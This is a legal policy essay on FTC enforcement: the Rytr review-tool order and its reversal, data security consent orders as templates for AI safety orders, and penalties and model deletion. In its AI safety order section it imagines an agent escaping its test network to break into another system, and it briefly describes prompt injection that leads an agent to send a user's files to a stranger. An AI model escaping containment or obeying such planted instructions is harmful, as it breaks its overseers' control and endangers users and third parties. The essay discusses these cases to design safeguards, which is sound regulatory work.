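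The FTC's *Decision and Order* followed on December 16, 2024, after a 3–2 vote. It barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews. Three consumer and privacy groups had asked the agency to also make Rytr restrict prompts plainly written to produce reviews in bulk. Technology groups and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the FTC was punishing a company for what its customers might do. In its replies, the FTC (2024) declined to add the restriction and said that offering a review generator was not unlawful in itself. It said its case rested on the unlimited volume of reviews the service could generate and on how little a user had to enter.

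Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, dissented. Ferguson argued that under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils, printers and Microsoft Word would also be breaking the law. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, described the tool as a drafting aid. A draft about dog shampoo, for example, might remind an owner to mention shedding, even if the owner had to correct it to say the dog was shedding more. Holyoak also thought it went too far to ban a useful feature because some people might misuse it.

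The dissenters' view prevailed after the change of administration. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* dates the cancellation of the Rytr order to December 22. Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador were the only commissioners who voted, and Rytr consented. Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said in the agency's announcement that it was wrong to condemn a technology because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

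### Was the FTC right to cancel the order?

The FTC started from the premise that a tool with legitimate uses is not inherently deceptive. Ferguson had compared Rytr's tool to the video recorder, which the Supreme Court refused in 1984 to treat as a copyright violation because it had substantial lawful uses. An honest customer could use Rytr to draft a review and then correct it. In canceling the order, the FTC maintained that even the original complaint had acknowledged this use. That overstates the complaint, because the paragraph the FTC cited mentions only that the tool wrote "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort".

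The fact that a feature could be used lawfully doesn't show how people actually used it. No one could write 83,000 honest reviews of moving services. The FTC could have compared how many reviews came from heavy users with how many came from people who generated one or two, but its complaint did not give a total. Lawful use is also a weaker defense to a claim of unfair facilitation. The company behind Qchex lost even though nearly half the money drawn through the service may have been legitimate.

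The FTC also reasoned that the provider of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the tool to break the law. This protects companies from liability for misuse they had no reason to expect. Rytr's records showed enormous numbers of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew what customers did with them. Still, a company has some reason to suspect a customer who orders 39,200 reviews of imitation luxury goods in a month. If companies can escape liability by never looking at their records, the rule gives them a reason not to look. The *Neovi* court refused to protect Qchex, a website that "turned a blind eye" to fraud, and neither dissent discussed that decision. But Qchex had received thousands of complaints, while the FTC did not allege that Rytr had received any.

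It is uncertain how much knowledge the current FTC would require. In his dissent, Ferguson accepted "reason to know" in one passage but concluded that the government must show the defendant "knew". The 2025 order referred to actual or constructive knowledge, which includes what a company should have known. That standard is easier for enforcers to meet and closer to *Neovi*.

The complaint's biggest weakness was the lack of proven injury. Supporters of the case had good evidence that fake reviews cause harm in general. Consumer Reports (2024) cited survey data on how many shoppers check reviews before buying something new, and Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that fake reviews reward dishonest businesses at the expense of honest ones. The statute also covers likely injury, and a handbag seller who generated thousands of reviews probably posted some of them. Still, the FTC had the generated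 text and could have searched for it on review sites, where a few dozen matches would have answered much of the criticism.

Finally, the FTC found that the complaint did not account for the tool's benefits. This was a fair objection to banning the whole function. But a limit of, say, 50 reviews a month would have preserved nearly everything Holyoak valued while making the tool almost useless for mass deception. If the FTC had challenged the lack of a limit, it would have had to weigh only the benefit of generating reviews by the thousand, which is small.

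The cancellation was therefore reasonable on the complaint as written, mainly because the complaint lacked evidence of injury. Rytr's conduct may still have been unlawful, since better evidence and a narrower order might have supported a case. The older theory also remains available. In November 2024, Ferguson and Holyoak both voted for a complaint accusing Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform, of providing others with the means to deceive. Ferguson called its alleged practices "very different from Rytr's", according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Takes a Jab at AI-Enabled Sitejabber for Deceptive Consumer Reviews* (2024).

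### A chatbot, a review mill and an undressing app

After Rytr, the FTC is likely to pursue the maker of a tool only if the maker supplies the deceptive material, the tool has no real lawful use, or the maker has reason to know that a customer will misuse it. The FTC will also want evidence of injury. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, must still follow *Neovi*, regardless of the FTC's current position. State courts often look to federal decisions when interpreting similar statutes, but they don't have to. Qchex had relied on several California rulings, presumably because they were more favorable to it, but the federal court declined to consider them.

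A general chatbot is the hardest target for enforcers. Suppose it has 100 million users, of whom 20,000 use it to write messages impersonating banks. That is one user in 5,000, a far smaller share than at Qchex, although it is more fraudulent accounts than Qchex ever froze. Knowing that some users are criminals should not make the company liable, because every email provider and phone company knows that too. But if the company's monitoring flags an account that has written 30,000 such messages and the company leaves it open, the company has reason to know what that customer is doing, even on the FTC's current view. Under *Neovi*, an enforcer could also challenge a weak system for detecting such accounts, if complaints had made the fraud predictable and a better system would have cost little.

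A fake-review generator advertised as producing "500 five-star reviews by tonight, no customers needed" is an easy case because it has no honest purpose. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the Rytr complaint if Rytr's tool had had no honest purpose. Businesses that bought the generator's reviews would also be breaking a specific rule, because the FTC banned buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, in 2024, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. A tool that asks what a customer bought and liked, then drafts one review for them to edit, would be lawful. Rytr's function was somewhere between these two examples.

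The means and instrumentalities theory is a poor fit for an app made to undress people in photographs. The user knows the image is fake and may say so when sharing it, in which case nobody is deceived but the person in the photograph is still humiliated. Unfair facilitation fits much better. The app creates the image, as Qchex created the checks, and the injury is predictable from the app's purpose. The person depicted did not consent and could avoid the risk only by keeping every photograph of themselves away from other people.

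The company might argue that some adults want such images of themselves. That benefit is real but small, and the company could preserve it by verifying that the user is the person in the photograph. If it doesn't, an enforcer can challenge the lack of verification without showing that the app has no lawful use. The enforcer should still find actual victims before suing, so that its complaint doesn't fail for the same reason as the one against Rytr.

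## Data security orders as a model for AI safety orders

An enforcer that wins or settles a case over an unsafe AI model still has to decide what the developer must do differently. The FTC has dealt with a similar problem in data security for more than twenty years. No federal statute tells businesses in general how to protect personal information, so the agency has developed its requirements settlement by settlement. By June 2024 it had brought 47 cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices (Messieh, 2024, *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*). The orders from these cases are the closest existing model for an order on AI safety.

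### From broken promises to weak security

The drug company Eli Lilly let visitors to its Prozac website sign up for email reminders to take their medication. In June 2001 an employee announced the end of the service in a message that showed all 669 subscribers one another's addresses. The FTC (2002) charged Lilly with deception because it had claimed to take appropriate measures to keep such information confidential. The employee had never before written a program like the one that sent the message, nobody with experience had checked it, and Lilly had violated several of its own written procedures. The settlement barred misleading claims about privacy and also made Lilly set up a four-stage security program, so the FTC was able to use a false statement to change how the company worked internally.

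Later that year the agency acted against Microsoft without any proven breach. Microsoft had advertised "powerful online security" for Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one account. The FTC's chairman said its review had found no actual breaches, only the potential for them, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC*. "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act," he said in the FTC (2002) announcement. Microsoft paid no fine but accepted a security program and an outside review every two years for 20 years. By the same reasoning, if a company claims that its AI agents cannot leave their test environment but its records show that the environment is weak, an enforcer could challenge the claim before any agent has left.

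Unlike those two cases, the 2005 case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of 150 warehouse stores, did not depend on something the company had promised. Thieves had put data from the magnetic stripes of customers' cards onto counterfeit cards and bought millions of dollars' worth of goods. The FTC (2005) charged that BJ's poor security was an unfair practice, and the company agreed to a security program with outside audits every other year for 20 years. Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* describes the case as the first in which the agency used Section 5 solely against a failure to protect personal information.

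In *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security*, Goldman (2005) complained that he could not tell what BJ's had done wrong, apart from getting caught, or how its practices differed from industry standards. The FTC had alleged that several lapses were unreasonable when "taken together", a phrase it used again in later complaints. Other companies could learn from this that the combination was unreasonable, but not which individual lapses they had to avoid.

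A more recent case is closer to AI because it concerned how a company developed and tested software. Illusory Systems, which did business as Nomad, ran an online service for transferring digital assets and advertised it as "security-first". According to the Federal Register (2025) notice of the proposed settlement, the FTC alleged that the company had not tested its code adequately, had no process for handling outsiders' reports of vulnerabilities, and had not used well-known technologies that would have limited users' losses. In August 2022 hackers took about $186 million. The company recovered and returned some of it, but users still lost more than $100 million. A complaint against an AI developer that released a poorly tested model and ignored researchers' warnings could follow almost the same outline.

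### What the court decided in Wyndham

The hotel group Wyndham refused to settle and argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taken payment card data from more than 619,000 consumers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had let its hotels store card numbers in readable text, and that the user name and password for one hotel's system were both "micros", after the system's developer. After the first attack, Wyndham did not check its network for the malware the hackers had used, and they used it again.

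In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit held that weak cybersecurity can be an unfair practice. Wyndham warned that the FTC could next sue supermarkets for leaving banana peels on the floor. The court answered that a supermarket where 619,000 customers had slipped would hardly deserve immunity. Wyndham also argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack it. The court replied that a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen, even if someone else committed the crime, and that it was especially implausible to call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. An AI developer whose safeguards fail against a trick that users have already published would have the same difficulty arguing that the failure was unforeseeable.

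Wyndham also argued that it lacked fair notice. The Constitution does not allow the government to punish people under a law that gives them no warning of what it forbids, and Wyndham said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security measures the FTC required. But courts apply that strict standard when they defer to an agency's interpretation, and Wyndham had insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. It was therefore entitled only to fair notice of what the statute itself meant. The court found that it had this notice because the statute sets out a cost-benefit test, the FTC had published a guide to protecting data, and the agency had already brought similar complaints. The repeated attacks on Wyndham further weakened its position.

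In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so the easier standard of notice will probably apply to most companies, including AI developers. A developer could still have a good defense if its model failed in a way nobody had anticipated. The Wyndham ruling is also a limited precedent, because the judges took the FTC's allegations as true and the company settled before trial.

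### Why the LabMD order failed

LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Someone had installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on its billing manager's computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading online. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

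An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against LabMD for lack of actual or likely substantial injury. The Commission reversed, reasoning that the disclosure itself harmed people's privacy and that the exposure was likely to cause further injury. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit did not resolve this dispute. It assumed that LabMD's negligence had been unfair but set the order aside because it did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. The order required a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information but gave no way to determine whether a program met that description.

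The court imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order because LabMD had not adopted a measure, x. The agency's expert would testify that a reasonable program needs x, and LabMD's expert would disagree. Since the order didn't mention x, the judge could not find clear and convincing evidence of a violation. If the judge ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, the FTC might return to demand y and then z, until the judge was managing the company's business. The court suggested that the FTC could have obtained a narrower order requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorized programs.

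The court also said that an unfair practice must both cause substantial injury and violate a well-established legal standard found in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. In LabMD's case the standard was negligence, which would also suit a chatbot that gives careless medical advice. It would be harder to find an established standard against making a user emotionally dependent. When the same court paused LabMD's order in 2016, it doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood, which would be a serious obstacle to a case about an improbable catastrophe.

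The Eleventh Circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But the FTC Act lets a company challenge a Commission order in any circuit where it does business, so a chatbot company could bring its challenge there. A company that settles gives up this right, but it can still object to a vague term if the FTC later seeks penalties for violating that term.

### A current order, clause by clause

After this defeat, the FTC held a hearing on how to improve its orders. It then made the orders' requirements more specific, increased its oversight of outside assessors, and gave executives and boards more responsibility, as PubKGroup's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes* describes. The order it issued to Illuminate Education on June 5, 2026, reflects these changes.

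Illuminate sells schools software for tracking grades, literacy and behavior. The FTC alleged that a vendor had warned the company of many weaknesses almost two years before a hacker obtained the data of 10.1 million students, including health-related information. The hacker had unrestricted access to students' data for 13 days. According to the FTC analysis of the settlement, Illuminate had stored data without encryption until at least January 2022 and had no comprehensive plan for responding to incidents until at least that November. It had also promised to notify schools promptly of any breach but did not. The agency alleged that readily available, fairly cheap measures could have addressed each security failure.

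The order bars Illuminate from misrepresenting how well it protects data or how quickly it will report a breach. The company must also delete personal information it no longer needs, a requirement the FTC strengthened after public comments, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026).

Within 90 days Illuminate must have a written security program and a qualified employee in charge of it. That employee reports to the board at least once a year and within 30 days of a reportable breach. The company must also assess foreseeable risks in writing every year, and again within 120 days of such a breach. It must then choose safeguards that reflect how much data is at risk, how sensitive the data is and how likely the harm is.

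The FTC's order against Illuminate also names specific safeguards, without which it would have had much the same weakness as LabMD's. The company must encrypt its databases of personal information and require its staff to log in with a second form of identification that resists phishing, which rules out codes sent by text message. It must end employees' access within 30 days after they stop needing it, scan its networks for vulnerabilities every four months and test them with a simulated attack at least once a year. A judge could check most of these duties against the company's records. Other terms are vague, such as "properly configured" firewalls and "timely" repairs. The main clause also requires a program that "protects" data, whereas LabMD's order required one "reasonably designed" to do so. Read literally, the new wording would make every breach a violation, but a court would probably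 hesitate to read it that way.

An outside assessor must review the program after its first 180 days and then every two years. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor. The assessor must look for gaps, explain why the evidence was sufficient, and state how many hours each member of the team worked. No finding may rely primarily on assertions by the company's management. The assessor must also give the FTC any relevant documents the agency requests, even if the company considers them confidential. Illuminate must send the first report to the FTC automatically, but later reports only on request, so the agency could miss a bad report if its staff do not ask for it.

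Each year, Illuminate's chief information security officer must certify that the company has carried out the order and has corrected or disclosed every serious violation it knows of. This gives a named executive a reason to ask questions, although an executive can truthfully be unaware of a problem that nobody has looked for. If Illuminate notifies any other government body of a breach, it must report to the FTC within 14 days, describing the cause (if known), the number of people affected and the steps it has taken.

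FTC staff may pose as customers to check Illuminate's compliance with its order. The order lasts 10 years, or longer if the government sues Illuminate for violating it. Illusory's proposed order would also last 10 years, compared with 20 for the orders against Microsoft and BJ's.

### Have such orders worked?

The best-known examples are discouraging. In 2012 Facebook accepted a 20-year order after the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. The order required a privacy program and an outside assessment every two years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly by letting apps collect data about their users' friends, even when those friends had limited their sharing. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

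The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy program for the two years ending in February 2017 and reported that its controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data through an app. Facebook's new order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, therefore required a more thorough assessor, a privacy committee on the board and regular certifications by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps in the privacy program. This was an improvement on the earlier assessments, but it also meant that the penalty had not solved the problem.

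Twitter's experience was similar. Its 2011 order followed two break-ins, including one by a hacker who used an automated tool to guess an employee's password. In 2020 intruders tricked employees into giving them access and took over the accounts of Barack Obama and Joe Biden, among others. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million because it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and also used them to target advertising. The practice lasted from 2013 to 2019, while the order was in force and through several outside assessments.

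Researchers had already criticized those assessments. *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016), by the law professor Chris Hoofnagle, explained that an assessment is weaker than an audit because the company can define the standard it has to meet. In a 2018 study of privacy audits under FTC orders, the lawyer Megan Gray found that some assessors had relied heavily on what management told them. Illuminate's order addresses both criticisms fairly well, but the company still selects and pays the assessor, who may hope for more work from it.

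The orders may have been useful despite these failures. Facebook and Twitter could not have faced such penalties under Section 5 for a first violation, so the orders at least made repeat violations expensive. It is much harder to know how many violations the orders prevented. Suppose 5% of all companies have a serious breach in a given year, compared with 8% of those under FTC orders. The orders might still be helping, because the FTC chose companies with poor security, and without orders their rate might have been 15%. A drop in breaches after an order would also be weak evidence that the order worked, since most companies improve their security after a breach anyway. A fair test would compare companies under orders with equally careless ones that the FTC never pursued, but outsiders rarely know which companies those are.

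### Do settlements make law?

Solove, a law professor, dates the start of the FTC's privacy and data security enforcement to the mid-1990s. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), he and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the agency's settlements had come to work like judges' decisions because lawyers study them, the agency tries to be consistent, and companies change their practices to avoid enforcement. Gus Hurwitz disagreed in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016), arguing that judges develop the common law by hearing both sides and explaining their decisions, whereas a company may accept an FTC order simply because a lawsuit would cost more.

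The judges in Wyndham took a position between these views. They thought the FTC's earlier complaints could have helped the company see that its security was inadequate, but agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were of little use for this. The distinction is sensible because a complaint describes conduct that the agency considers unlawful, while a company may agree to an order that requires more than the law does.

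AI developers should treat the failures alleged in an FTC complaint as a warning, but not assume that every clause in another company's order applies to them. This could matter after the first settlement over AI safety. If a small developer accepted an unusual clause to avoid a trial, the FTC might copy it into later orders.

### What an AI safety order could contain

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot and tests more capable agents on its own servers. The developer told customers that the agents could not reach the internet during tests, but one did and broke into another company's system. The chatbot has also encouraged several users to harm themselves. If the FTC charged the developer with deception and unfairness and the developer settled, the order could adapt the Illuminate terms as follows.

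| Clause | Illuminate's order | A possible AI safety order |
|---|---|---|
| Public claims | No misrepresentations about data protection or breach notices | No misrepresentations about test results, safeguards or controls on agents |
| Safety program | Written program, a qualified person in charge, reports to the board | The same, with power for that person to delay a release |
| Risk assessment | Every year and after a breach | Before each major release, before staff use a more capable agent, and after an incident |
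| Named safeguards | Encryption, secure logins, limits on access | Isolated test networks, limited passwords and permissions for agents, activity logs, a tested way to stop an agent, crisis resources in conversations about suicide |
| Testing | Scans every four months, a simulated attack every year | Tests of long conversations and of agents after every major update |
| Outside assessor | After 180 days, then every two years | Before each major release, and at least once a year |
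| Certification | Yearly, by the security chief | Yearly, by the chief executive, with a list of serious known failures |
| Incident reports | Within 14 days of telling another government body | Within three days of learning that an agent broke its limits or that a user may have suffered serious harm |
| Duration | 10 years | 10 years, with a review of the technical terms every two |

LabMD shows how to word these clauses. A clause requiring "reasonable safeguards against loss of control" would invite the same contest between experts that the Eleventh Circuit imagined. The order could instead forbid the developer to test an agent on any computer that can connect to addresses outside a written list. A judge could check compliance from the network's records. This rule would not prevent every escape, since an agent might find a flaw in the software that enforces the list. The order should therefore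 also require someone to monitor the connections and shut down the test if any goes to an address not on the list.

Published promises would make the order easier to write, as they did in the Lilly case. If the developer's safety framework commits it to certain tests before a release, the FTC could turn that commitment into an enforceable term, and the developer would have difficulty arguing that wording it had written itself was too vague. But this approach would be toughest on developers with ambitious frameworks. Unless the order took its safeguards from another source, a developer with a weak framework, or none, would benefit from having promised less.

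The analogy also holds for known weaknesses. Illuminate's vendor had warned the company long before the breach, and AI developers likewise receive warnings from their own staff, users and outside researchers. An AI safety order could require the developer to record each serious warning, assign someone to investigate it, and write down within 30 days what it had decided and why. Executives would then find it difficult to say that nobody had told them. Staff might become more cautious about what they wrote, so the order should also protect people who report problems.

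Outside assessment would also transfer fairly easily, because independent groups already test some models before release. But the FTC would have to change the schedule. If Illuminate uses all the time its order allows, its first assessment may not be ready until about 13 months after the order takes effect. By then, an AI developer might have replaced its model more than once. The FTC might also struggle to find assessors who understand the most capable models and don't depend on the few developers of those models for work and access.

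The comparison is less useful where nobody agrees on what is safe enough. Security experts generally accept that a company should encrypt sensitive data, so the FTC can order it. No comparable standard exists for how often a chatbot may mishandle a conversation about suicide. An order could set a limit, such as one harmful reply in 10,000 test conversations, but a developer could meet it by making the chatbot refuse to discuss distress. So the order would also have to limit unnecessary refusals, and the parties would have to agree on who judges the replies. These limits would be compromises, but the developer would at least know what it had to do.

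A company can usually repair a flaw in ordinary software with an update, but some failures of AI systems have no known fix. For example, an agent that reads websites may come across hidden instructions to send its user's files to a stranger. Developers can make this attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out, and retraining a model to resist one version may leave it open to another. If an order copied Illuminate's duty to repair serious vulnerabilities, the developer might have to withdraw the agent to comply. A better clause would let the developer choose between fixing the weakness, asking the user to approve risky actions, and cutting off the agent's access to sensitive files. The FTC could still require withdrawal if none of these reduced the danger enough.

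People who never used the product would be harder to protect under an AI safety order. Data security orders already protect some people in this position. Illuminate's customers were schools, but the order protects students, and LabMD worked for doctors but held their patients' records. Those companies had files on the people at risk, so they could work out whom to notify. An AI developer may know nothing about the stranger whose server its agent enters, or the person a user harasses with its chatbot. An incident clause modeled on Illuminate's would also miss many of these cases, because it applies only if another law requires the company to notify a government body about exposed personal information. An AI order would need its own definition of an incident, based on what the agent did or the harm that followed, and would need to require the developer to warn the owner of any system its agent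 had entered.

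## Money, model deletion and other remedies

An enforcer that can order a developer to change how it tests its models needs separate legal authority to make the developer repay the customers it misled or give up what it earned from them. The FTC has little of this authority in a first case, whereas most state attorneys general can ask for penalties as soon as they sue.

### Why a first violation usually costs nothing

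As Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains, the FTC can't normally get civil penalties for unfair or deceptive advertising alone. For decades the agency partly filled this gap with Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. Courts accepted that a judge who could issue an injunction could also order the defendant to return money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), such orders became the FTC's main way of getting money from first-time violators.

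The U.S. Supreme Court ended the FTC's use of Section 13(b) to obtain restitution in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). A district court had ordered Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion because his companies deceived people who took out payday loans, which are small, short-term loans at high interest. All nine justices agreed that Section 13(b) did not authorize the award. They reasoned that the section provides for injunctions, which control future conduct, while restitution repairs past harm. Two years after passing Section 13(b), Congress had also added Section 19, which allows monetary relief on certain conditions. The Court thought Congress was unlikely to have done this if the FTC could already get the same money without meeting those conditions. The FTC argued that its other powers were too weak to compensate consumers, and the Court told it to take that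 argument to Congress.

Section 19 still allows the FTC to recover money for a first violation, but the process is slow. The agency must first win a case before its own tribunal and wait until the order is final, which may require waiting for a federal appeal. It must then sue in a district court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The court can order refunds or damages and can cancel contracts, but it cannot award punitive damages. The FTC generally has to start the first case within three years of the conduct.

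Suppose a company uses a safety claim it knows is false to sell a million chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month and keep those subscribers for six months. It collects $120 million. Under Section 13(b), a district court could quickly order the company to drop the claim but could not make it return the money. Through the longer route, a court could order refunds, though the company would argue that subscribers got a useful product and should receive only partial refunds. People who used the free version paid nothing, so refunds would not help them.

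The dishonesty requirement also makes Section 19 poorly suited to cases about unsafe products. A developer that carelessly releases a chatbot that harms people may have acted unfairly without being dishonest, in which case the victims can get nothing under Section 19. A company can still agree to pay in a first settlement, as DoNotPay did.

### When the FTC can seek penalties

*Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (eCFR, 2025) sets the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. The figure usually rises with inflation every January, but it did not in 2026 because the White House budget office told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts, as the Federal Maritime Commission (2026) explained when it left its own penalties unchanged.

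Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* notes that each day of a continuing failure to obey an order counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored one clause of its order for a year could therefore owe about $19.4 million. The total could be far higher if a court counted each misled customer instead.

A company can also owe penalties in its first case if it broke a specific FTC rule and knew or should have known it was doing so. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists rules on telemarketing, customer reviews and "Made in USA" labels, along with a statute on online subscriptions. None of them concerns the safety of AI models. A new rule would take years because the FTC would have to hold hearings and show that the practice it targeted was widespread.

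The subscription statute might still apply to some safety claims. The FTC used it to obtain one of its largest recoveries, a 2025 settlement over Amazon's Prime memberships. The agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* puts the settlement at $1 billion in penalties and $1.5 billion in refunds. The statute requires a seller to disclose all material terms before taking a customer's billing details. In a 2021 case against the cinema subscription service MoviePass, the FTC treated undisclosed limits on the service itself as material terms. One commissioner dissented, arguing that Congress had meant only the terms of the subscription. On the majority's reading, the FTC could seek penalties from an AI company that concealed a serious safety failure from paying subscribers, though this would extend the statute further than the MoviePass case did.

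The remaining route is a notice of penalty offenses. Once the FTC has condemned a practice in a fully litigated case, it can send the decision to other companies and seek penalties from any that knowingly do the same thing. In 2023 it sent about 670 sellers of supplements and similar products a notice covering health or safety claims made without reliable scientific evidence. The notice relied on old decisions about ordinary consumer goods. The FTC could send the same notice to AI developers now, without first winning a case against one of them.

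A developer that received the notice could ask a court to reconsider the facts and the law, and could argue that decisions about pills have little bearing on chatbots. That argument would be fair on how much evidence a chatbot safety claim needs, but weaker on whether it needs any. The notice would cost almost nothing and would at least make an unsupported safety claim financially risky. But judges do not have to impose the maximum penalty. For rule violations and penalty offenses, they must consider how blameworthy the company was, its record, its ability to pay and whether the penalty would put it out of business.

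### Orders to delete a model

A small penalty may not deter a company that has already built a valuable product with data it should not have had. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to delete the product as well.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default, and until April 2019 they could not turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them, and used faces from users' photos to develop recognition software for business customers. Everalbum paid no money under the 2021 settlement, but it had to delete the photos from closed accounts and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

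A year later the FTC applied the same remedy to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The agency alleged that the company had collected their data without proper parental consent. WW had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. The FTC could seek that penalty for a first violation because WW had allegedly broken the children's privacy rule.

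The 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to a complaint about an unsafe model. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy and had used poor-quality images, which led to thousands of false matches. Employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models developed from them.

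Even in Rite Aid, the deletion clause covered only the images and what the company had made from them, so the case does not show that the FTC can order a company to delete a model because it is dangerous. The five-year ban, rather than the deletion, protected shoppers from further false matches. It would have worked just as well if Rite Aid had bought its software from a supplier that trained it lawfully.

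The reasoning behind deletion is much weaker for a lawfully trained model. If the company described the model falsely, it can correct the description and keep the model. If the model is unsafe, an order can keep it off the market until the company has fixed it and tested the repair. Deleting it would also destroy material that researchers need to find out what went wrong. The argument for deletion is strongest when a model is dangerous merely to possess, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon and the company cannot protect it from theft. The FTC would then have to prove that keeping the model was likely to injure people, which is difficult before anyone has stolen it.

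Deletion fits better where a developer has trained a model on its users' conversations. Florida alleges that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without parental consent and uses conversations to improve ChatGPT by default, according to PPC Land (2026). If a court found both allegations true and the children's conversations had gone into training, the WW settlement would be a close precedent. An enforcer could also argue that a false promise of safety had persuaded users to share their conversations. That argument is less direct than the one against Everalbum, because Everalbum had misled people about what it did with their photos.

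Even then, deleting a whole frontier model would be drastic. The children's messages might be a tiny part of its training data, yet developers have no reliable way to remove their influence completely without retraining the model. A court could instead order the company to delete the conversations and repeat only the training stage that used them. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC can impose deletion on a company that refuses. A developer might argue that deletion takes its profits, which *AMG* forbids under Section 13(b). The FTC could answer that *AMG* was about money and that a deletion order controls the company's future use of the model.

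### How courts count violations

States can seek penalties without an earlier order. In its first case against OpenAI, Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation and for disgorgement, the surrender of profits. The penalty applies only to willful violations, but under Florida law a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

The total penalty depends mostly on what counts as one violation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company displays 25 misleading safety statements on its website for a year. Its three million Florida users each see 20 of the statements, and 30,000 Florida parents open accounts for their children after reading them.

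| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement | 25 | $250,000 |
| Each statement, each day | 9,125 | $91 million |
| Each parent who opened an account | 30,000 | $300 million |
| Each Florida user | 3 million | $30 billion |
| Each time a user saw a statement | 60 million | $600 billion |

Judges choose a method of counting violations to suit the facts. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person misled, however many falsehoods that person was told. In a more recent California case, Johnson & Johnson had played down the risks of its pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge counted 275,195 misleading communications, such as brochures, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the state's maximum, for a total of $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court cut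 the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what sales representatives said to doctors.

An AI company would find that last defense hard to use, because its servers may record how many people opened a page and it usually has a copy of what the page said. It might do better to argue that many visitors never read the statement, or that a count in the millions produces an absurd result. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the California courts compare a penalty with the harm and with the company's fault and ability to pay. The largest figures in the table are therefore useful to a state mainly as a threat during settlement talks.

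Juries have nevertheless accepted large violation counts. New Mexico's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million verdict against Meta implies at least 75,000 violations.

### What the states got from Meta

The August 2026 settlement that ended the other states' cases against Meta best shows what attorneys general can obtain together. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, including at least $1.5 billion to California, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. It also agreed to set default time limits and turn off features such as "like" counts. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* puts the maximum at $17.1 billion. Ortutay and colleagues count 48 states in the settlement, while News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) counts 47, plus the District of Columbia and some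 territories.

Meta owes the full settlement only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. This condition gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's competitors and protects Meta from being the only company with stricter limits on teenagers.

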